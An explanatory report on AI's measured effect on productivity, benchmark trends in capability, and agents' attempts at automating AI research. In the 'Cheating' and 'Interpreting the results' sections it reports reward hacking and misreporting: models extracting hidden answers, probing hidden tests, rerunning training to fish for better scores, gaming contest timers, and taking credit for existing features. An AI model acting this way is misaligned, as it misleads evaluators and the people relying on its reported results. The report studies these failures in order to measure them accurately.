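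If AI lets people do more in the same time, it should eventually raise labour productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half as fast as in the boom of 1995–2004, according to Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.1% a year, by a calculation of the Harvard economist Jason Furman that appears in 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*

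Estimates for single years vary more. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported one expert's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (The Nightly, reprinted from The Economist) put growth that year at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average.

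Even if productivity growth has risen, AI may not be the reason. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for changes in hours or in how fully companies use their staff and equipment. For example, a half-empty restaurant that fills up serves more meals per hour of work without any new technology.

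Economists also look at total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its workers and equipment together. Buying a worker a second machine can raise labour productivity without raising this broader measure. Fortune (2026) reported in May that labour productivity had grown solidly, while total factor productivity had grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that by his calculations total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

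Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, takes a middle position. He wrote in November that AI was probably starting to raise productivity a little, but the signs were "debatable and not large". In July he had estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

Furman finds AI's effect on spending much clearer. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. The first figure is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Neither figure measures productivity, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one later does anything useful with it.

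### Slow adoption or overstated ability

One would expect small gains if few companies use AI well. In December 2025, only 17% of US businesses in a Census Bureau survey reported using AI, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly by mid-2026, but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. According to Furman, most companies have not adopted AI at scale, some have become less productive while they learn to use it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains.

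Large gains at a few companies can be hard to see in national figures. Suppose companies that produce 10% of the economy's output become 15% more productive, companies that produce another 20% become 3% less productive, and productivity at the rest does not change. Productivity across the economy rises by only about 0.9%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, less than the gap between rival estimates for 2025.

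History also suggests that adoption can take a long time. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, described how factories had to change their layout before they could benefit from electricity. Older factories had a central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electric motors made a different layout possible, but owners had to redesign the building to use it. This supports the normal-technology argument that institutions take years to adapt.

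Furman believes that AI's ability is far ahead of its measured effects. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 people when he ran it. He knows this work well, but he did not test the estimate. He also distinguishes between reproducing the council's past work and deciding what it should do next.

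On the Remote Labor Index and at Epoch AI, the models had the tools, the time and evaluators who were ready to accept good work, but they did not finish most of the jobs well enough. Slow adoption cannot explain those failures. Epoch AI partly automated its basic charts once Fable 5.1 could make them reliably, which suggests that ability can be the main obstacle at an organisation that is eager to use AI. A bank or a hospital would have more rules to satisfy before it could do the same.

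People's impressions may exaggerate the benefits too. In an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, respondents reported larger productivity gains than researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The Atlanta Fed explained the gap by saying that the extra output would come later. The executives may instead have been too optimistic, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

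The tests are good evidence that headline scores overstate how much work AI can finish alone, but weaker evidence that AI is of little use to people who check and correct it. AI is evidently useful enough at the companies that have made large gains, so slow adoption probably explains much of the gap in national figures. Lack of ability better explains the gap on complete projects done without supervision.

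Better data could show whether the main obstacle is adoption or the models' ability. If it is adoption, companies should become more productive as they gain experience with the same model and reorganise their work around it. If it is ability, experienced users should gain little more until a better model arrives, and then improve quickly. Researchers would need records from the same companies over several years, showing which model they used, how much usable work they produced, and how many hours staff spent checking and fixing the AI's output. Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't would not be enough, because well-run companies may adopt it first. A large employer could avoid that problem by choosing at random which offices get a new model and which get help reorganising their work.

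## Whether AI progress has become faster

AI models could be improving faster than before even though they still fail most freelance projects. Only a few measures go back far enough to test this, and they mostly cover software and mathematics. On most of them, progress sped up around 2024. The most likely cause is a new training method that people developed, so the change is not in itself evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

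### Steady growth and acceleration

Exponential growth can be steady, though people often say "exponential" when they mean "accelerating". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from one hour to two, four and eight at seven-month intervals. This growth is a straight line on a chart where every doubling is an equal step upwards. Progress accelerates when each doubling takes less time than the last, which makes the line bend upwards.

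Steady exponential growth doesn't need a feedback loop, because the inputs to AI can grow exponentially without help from AI. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in AI training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, when models could contribute almost nothing to research. If each doubling of compute makes the horizon a fixed number of times longer, investors can keep the horizon growing exponentially just by increasing the budget exponentially.

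A steady doubling rate doesn't rule out a feedback loop. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping the rate from falling. A rising rate would be better evidence for the loop, but a surge of investment or a better training method could also cause it.

### METR's time horizons

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months, perhaps faster from 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the older pace and about 10-fold at the newer one.

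Much of this change is not recent. In January 2026, METR (2026) compared its original tasks with a revised set and estimated the doubling time on each for the period since 2024:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
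| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

The November pace is therefore no faster than the one METR had already measured for the period since 2024. The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks, since revising the tasks for the January figures shortened the doubling time by almost a fifth.

The old and new paces lead to very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the 27 hours that the best public models reached in the November update, it would reach 167 hours in less than ten months. But METR (2026) warns that horizons this long are hard to interpret, because all of its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration.

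### Longer tasks and human times

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the earlier tasks. Measurements below 16 hours were also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

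The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The old trend, a doubling every seven months, would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and the new trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, to about 47. METR measured 27 hours, which is well above the old trend but below the new one. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between.

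The human times are uncertain too. For the earlier tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and gave them the same instructions as the models. METR used only the successful attempts, and in the largest group of tasks only 286 of 558 timed attempts succeeded. The professionals also had to learn about each problem from scratch, so METR thinks their times are longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job.

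*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, each doubling still takes the same number of months.

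An error that grows with task length could distort the measured pace, however. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR did, the longest tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster. Conversely, METR may overestimate how long a task takes people, which would make a model that completes the task look more capable than it is. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

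### Epoch AI's comparison of trends

A trend on one set of tasks might be peculiar to those tasks, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a straight line, which on these scales means steady progress. Others bent upwards to different degrees, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earlier AI models, measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added the next model and repeated this. The main test was how well a curve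 predicted the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines predicted those three best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration.

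WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. This result fits the idea that such training caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily fail to show up in it.

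### Why a new training method is not a feedback loop

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Around that time, laboratories also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to give models more compute for working out an answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes. People introduced all of them, and the best models of 2024 probably contributed little to the research behind them, because those models could reliably complete only short software tasks.

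A new method can make the line steeper once, after which it may stay straight, while a feedback loop should keep making it steeper. The two can look alike for years. For example, a feedback loop might make each doubling 10% shorter than the last, starting at seven months. After six doublings, or nearly three years, the next would take 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's latest figure.

Some estimates suggest a more gradual change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But few models set records in a single year, so these differences could be noise.

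*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows how much forecasts depend on the choice of growth curve, which the past data do not determine. Its average forecast for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with one kind of accelerating growth. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July 2032 with exponential growth and December 2029 with accelerating growth.

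A second acceleration in 2026 would be better evidence that AI speeds up its own progress, since models were by then writing much of the laboratories' code. Some people thought they saw one that spring. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced Mythos Preview two months later. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version were in line with the existing trend.

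In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the jump. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. Models might have learned general skills, such as correcting their own mistakes, that help with tasks of any length. Or AI might have sped up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two most plausible, because researchers' estimates of how much the previous model had helped them were too small to explain such a large jump.

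Forecasts made before the jump have held up fairly well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had made her think this was much too low, but METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to it. The public data therefore show no clear sign of a second bend, though they may miss one inside a laboratory. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal index has been about twice as fast since October 2025.

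### Cheating

Scores also depend on how the tester treats cheating, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
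|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the latest pace. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. It normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the goal is to measure work that a user could rely on. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. If newer models cheat more, this rule could make progress look slower than it is, while undetected cheating would make it look faster.

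### The missing scale

Even perfect tests would not settle how fast AI is improving, because no one has a scale of capability with equal units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts this with temperature, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. It is unclear whether going from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour one is as big an improvement as going from ten hours to 20, or to 11.

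Lewis concludes that horizons cannot directly measure capability. If every extra hour were an equal improvement, the step from Opus 4.5 (a horizon of about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be bigger than all previous progress in AI, which seems absurd. The same history looks much steadier if every doubling is an equal improvement.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence that doublings of the time horizon are not equally difficult. Among 228 tasks, those that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while models were passing through the easier range, but it cannot explain the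 rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

The problem of scale is more serious for a gradual bend than for a sudden one. Stretching the scale smoothly can straighten a gentle curve, but removing a sharp corner would require the scale to change abruptly at the level models had reached when the corner appeared. The break that Epoch AI found in three measures is therefore reasonably good evidence that something changed in 2024, even if "two to three times as fast" has no exact meaning.

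Lewis objects that the ECI and time horizons may share the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If the 2024 benchmarks were unusually sensitive to small improvements, several measures could have jumped together. The new training methods are a simpler explanation, because they were meant to improve the skills on which scores rose faster.

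### Beyond software and mathematics

Epoch AI warns that its three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Tasks whose answers a computer can't easily check may not have benefited as much.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in other fields too, though at very different time horizons. But many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume that success falls with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks. It also excluded benchmarks on which length barely predicted success, and length may predict success just as poorly in some professional work. Most importantly, exponential growth in another field does not show that growth there has become faster.

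According to Newsroom America, models are improving on METR's newer open-ended tasks, which are hard to score, but METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Records of real work inside AI companies suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons at 80% success. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores.

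A fixed gap of this kind would not affect the pace, since both horizons could still double at the same rate. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But four months is short, and staff may have given better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

Most tests of professional work are too new to show a change of pace. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Harvey's legal benchmark all appeared after the first reasoning models, so they have little or no earlier trend for comparison. On OpenAI's HealthBench, the reasoning model o3 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. This looks like the one-off jump that Epoch AI found in other measures, but one older model's score is not enough to tell how fast medical scores were rising before. In most professions,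 models have clearly improved, but no one has shown that the improvement is accelerating.

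## Which parts of AI research AI can do

Progress has been fastest in software and mathematics, which make up much, but not all, of AI research. A research project usually involves coming up with an idea, designing an experiment, coding and running it, interpreting the results and writing them up. Current models can write the code and run the experiments, often without help. They are much worse at inventing methods and at recognising when their evidence is weak or their approach has failed.

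Most tests cover only part of this process. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that researchers at frontier companies do, and warns against making forecasts from the few that are easy to measure. For example, a model that can adjust a small language model might be unable to coordinate five projects with no clear criterion for success.

### Finding an idea

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which the agents had never seen.

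Ordinary reinforcement learning often trains a model only on whether a whole attempt succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that also uses richer feedback, such as an error message. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included and recalculates the probability of each token. These revised probabilities indicate where the attempt went wrong, and training moves the model towards them. SDPO does not need a stronger model as a teacher.

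GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method when compared after similar amounts of time. A generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower. Sol seems to have got its gain by copying methods it already had access to.

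GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, but neither model fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Models therefore struggled to make the idea work even when they did not have to come up with it themselves.

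In speed contests, AI models have improved results but produced few new ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps to reach a set level of error, and the human record was 2,600. Without internet access, Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the record. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled published work.

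In another contest, agents tried to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the human record by 7.6%, mainly by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. Researchers had long used this trick on a larger image collection, but no earlier public entry to this contest had used it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the trick but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that a known entry already used it. Applying an old idea in a new place is useful research, which these slightly older models did not manage here.

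In contests and InnovationEval, the agent is told what to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used open questions instead. In their "shadow evaluations", part of a project called CRUX, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. An author of each paper found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the human team's early ideas, but the agents had problems later.

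### Designing the experiment

Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPU time for experiments in each main run. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left.

Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Failure on such data is weak evidence against an idea, but the agents treated it as decisive. After a few signals failed to detect changes in the tables, one agent argued that no useful signal of that kind existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents usually tried their most ambitious hypothesis first, so they rejected it too hastily and were left with their least interesting ideas.

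Better models make fewer mistakes of this kind, at least in contests. Prime Intellect found that weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or treated a crash caused by their own bug as proof that an idea was wrong. The strongest models repeated tests with borderline results from different random starting points. They also retried rejected ideas after the recipe changed, and Opus 5 set one of its records this way.

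Anthropic's weak-to-strong project is the most impressive example of agents designing experiments. It studied whether a weak model can train a stronger one, because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The weak model's performance is the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers is the ceiling. If the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80, a method that scores 64.6 recovers 23% of the gap and one that scores 79.4 recovers 97%.

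According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum, each starting from a deliberately vague direction. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

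The agents put in far more time than the people did. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would total 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. People chose the problem and the scoring rule. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But both models in the experiment were small, and Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited only that pair of small models.

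Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more encouraging results in an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving a model's general ability. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten, and the best one for deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that no one has tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and that studies on production-grade models are still to come.

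### Writing the code and running it

Agents are strongest at engineering. In the shadow evaluations, they repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled the finished papers. The only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them. When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators before the study what would happen, nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

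AI was already improving a laboratory's own training code in 2025. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money because training is so expensive, but it would not noticeably change the pace of research.

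Newer agents can make much larger improvements to small programs, as Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of a training test showed. Gains on research code are usually smaller. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four agents published machine-learning methods for 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to do better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average improvement, 10.4%, but two benchmarks accounted for more than half of the total, and it averaged about 5% on the other 18.

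In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training and check that it was working.

Sol did only part of the work of building Luna. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted them for Luna and ran the job, which Liu said might have taken two staff researchers an extra two weeks. That is a substantial saving of researchers' time on a commercial product, and better evidence of practical value than a contest score, but it doesn't show that Sol can devise a training recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the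 company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible, according to R&D World.

### Interpreting the results

Training results vary by chance, so a researcher has to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. In InnovationEval, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

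Fable 5 also exploited the rules of the image contest. Its best entry appeared to be 22% faster than the human record, but the lead fell to 7.6% when Fulcrum removed the changes that made no real difference to training. One trick was to wait 60 seconds before the timer started so that the chip could cool down and run faster. In another run, Fable 5 kept resubmitting its program to try to get a faster machine. In its final report on that run, it took credit for features that were already in the recipe it started with.

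In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But when AI reviewers criticised the basic design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. After one of these reviews, an agent declared its paper complete with seven hours left.

Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests that models are getting better at such decisions, but it covered only single moments in projects that people were running. Deciding to abandon several days of work is harder, because many small results may look acceptable even when the whole project is failing.

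### Writing up

The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the one on personas 2 and the one on tables 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged". That paper had no figures in its main text, while the human-written paper had 15. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them without a review.

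Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five weaknesses:

- The agents misjudged how good the research had to be.
- They did not respond creatively when a design had flaws.
- They rarely abandoned a failing approach.
- They managed time and money badly, leaving over half of their model budget unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions, such as the page limit.

The InnovationEval reports made the agents' work look better than it was. They described the agents' methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work that the methods built on. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time that the agents save.

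Automated reviewers have rated AI-written papers more favorably than human experts have. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer to compare agents' papers with 200 human submissions to a leading conference. Papers by the agent Claude Code averaged 5.45, between the rejected human papers at 5.34 and the accepted ones at 5.59. But the tool is a poor measure of quality, since its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by only a quarter of a point. It was also the most lenient of the automated reviewers in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

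### Why a fixed score helps

In most of the successes, someone had already decided what counted as better, and a computer could measure it. An agent can then make progress by trial and error. If one change in fifty speeds up a program, an agent that tries 500 changes and measures each one accurately will find about ten improvements. It doesn't need to predict which changes will work or understand why they do.

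An open research question has no score to measure the agent's progress. The agent has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them and when to give up. Running more experiments does not help if they all use the wrong data. Reinforcement learning also relies on scored tasks, so models have had far more practice at improving a score than at choosing what to measure.

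InnovationEval also had a fixed score, so that alone doesn't explain the agents' success in the contests. The contests probably suit them better because small changes add up and each test takes fairly few resources. A new training method may show no benefit until every part of it works, so trial and error gives less guidance. A score also gives agents a reason to cheat, which may be why they gamed InnovationEval and the image contest but honestly reported negative results in the shadow evaluations.

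Reliable AI reviewers could make open questions more like scored tasks. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

It is also unclear how much open-ended research a laboratory needs. If most progress comes from many small, measurable improvements, as Clark argues, agents can already do much of the work. If progress depends more on deciding what to measure, agents' failures at open-ended research matter more than their successes on measurable tasks.

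### What small samples and budgets leave open

The shadow evaluations covered only two questions, too few to show how often agents would fail across AI research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused them. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, already doubted that recursive self-improvement was near. They disclosed this and released the reviews and the logs they could make public.

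InnovationEval compared the agents with just one human invention, SDPO. People choose which methods to publish, so SDPO is a success selected from many attempts, and most human researchers given the same budget might not have matched it either. The 15% figure therefore shows how far Sol was from a very good result. Comparing Sol with a typical researcher would require a group of people doing the same task.

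Contests have more runs, but their results vary widely from run to run. After 24 hours, Fable 5's best run in Prime Intellect's contest was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5's. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, so the lead could easily have been luck. Fable 5's much larger lead at the end is more convincing, but its best run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's.

Short tests can understate what an AI can do. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap to the human record after a day and 82% after nearly nine days. But the shadow evaluations suggest that a larger budget would not always help. Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for improving its paper. An agent that managed the same budget well might have done better.

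Frontier laboratories also work at a much larger scale than these tests. OpenRSI, an early-stage research project, is planning tests that use more than 18,000 GPU-hours per run, six times InnovationEval's budget. Such tests could show whether agents' improvements still work on larger models, which the weak-to-strong project left in doubt.

Access to models is another limit. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score on InnovationEval, although the model still won Prime Intellect's contest. No one has published a shadow evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

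## How much AI speeds up the laboratories

AI can speed up a laboratory without being good at open-ended research, because so much of the work is writing code and running experiments. The size of the effect depends on which of three measures is used. Coding speed is how fast someone writes a given piece of software. Researcher uplift covers all of a person's effective output, including coding. Overall speed-up measures the laboratory's total progress, which also depends on compute. Coding speed usually gives the largest figure and overall speed-up the smallest, so people who confuse them can be off by a factor of several.

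The best public estimate for a single company is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until a year earlier, mostly because of AI. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

### Trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

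In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR does not trust these figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

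METR can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%.

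METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. Measuring the speed-up will get harder as models improve, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks.

### What technical workers report

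METR also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little value to the project.

In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. On one wording, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

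Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since METR recruited largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

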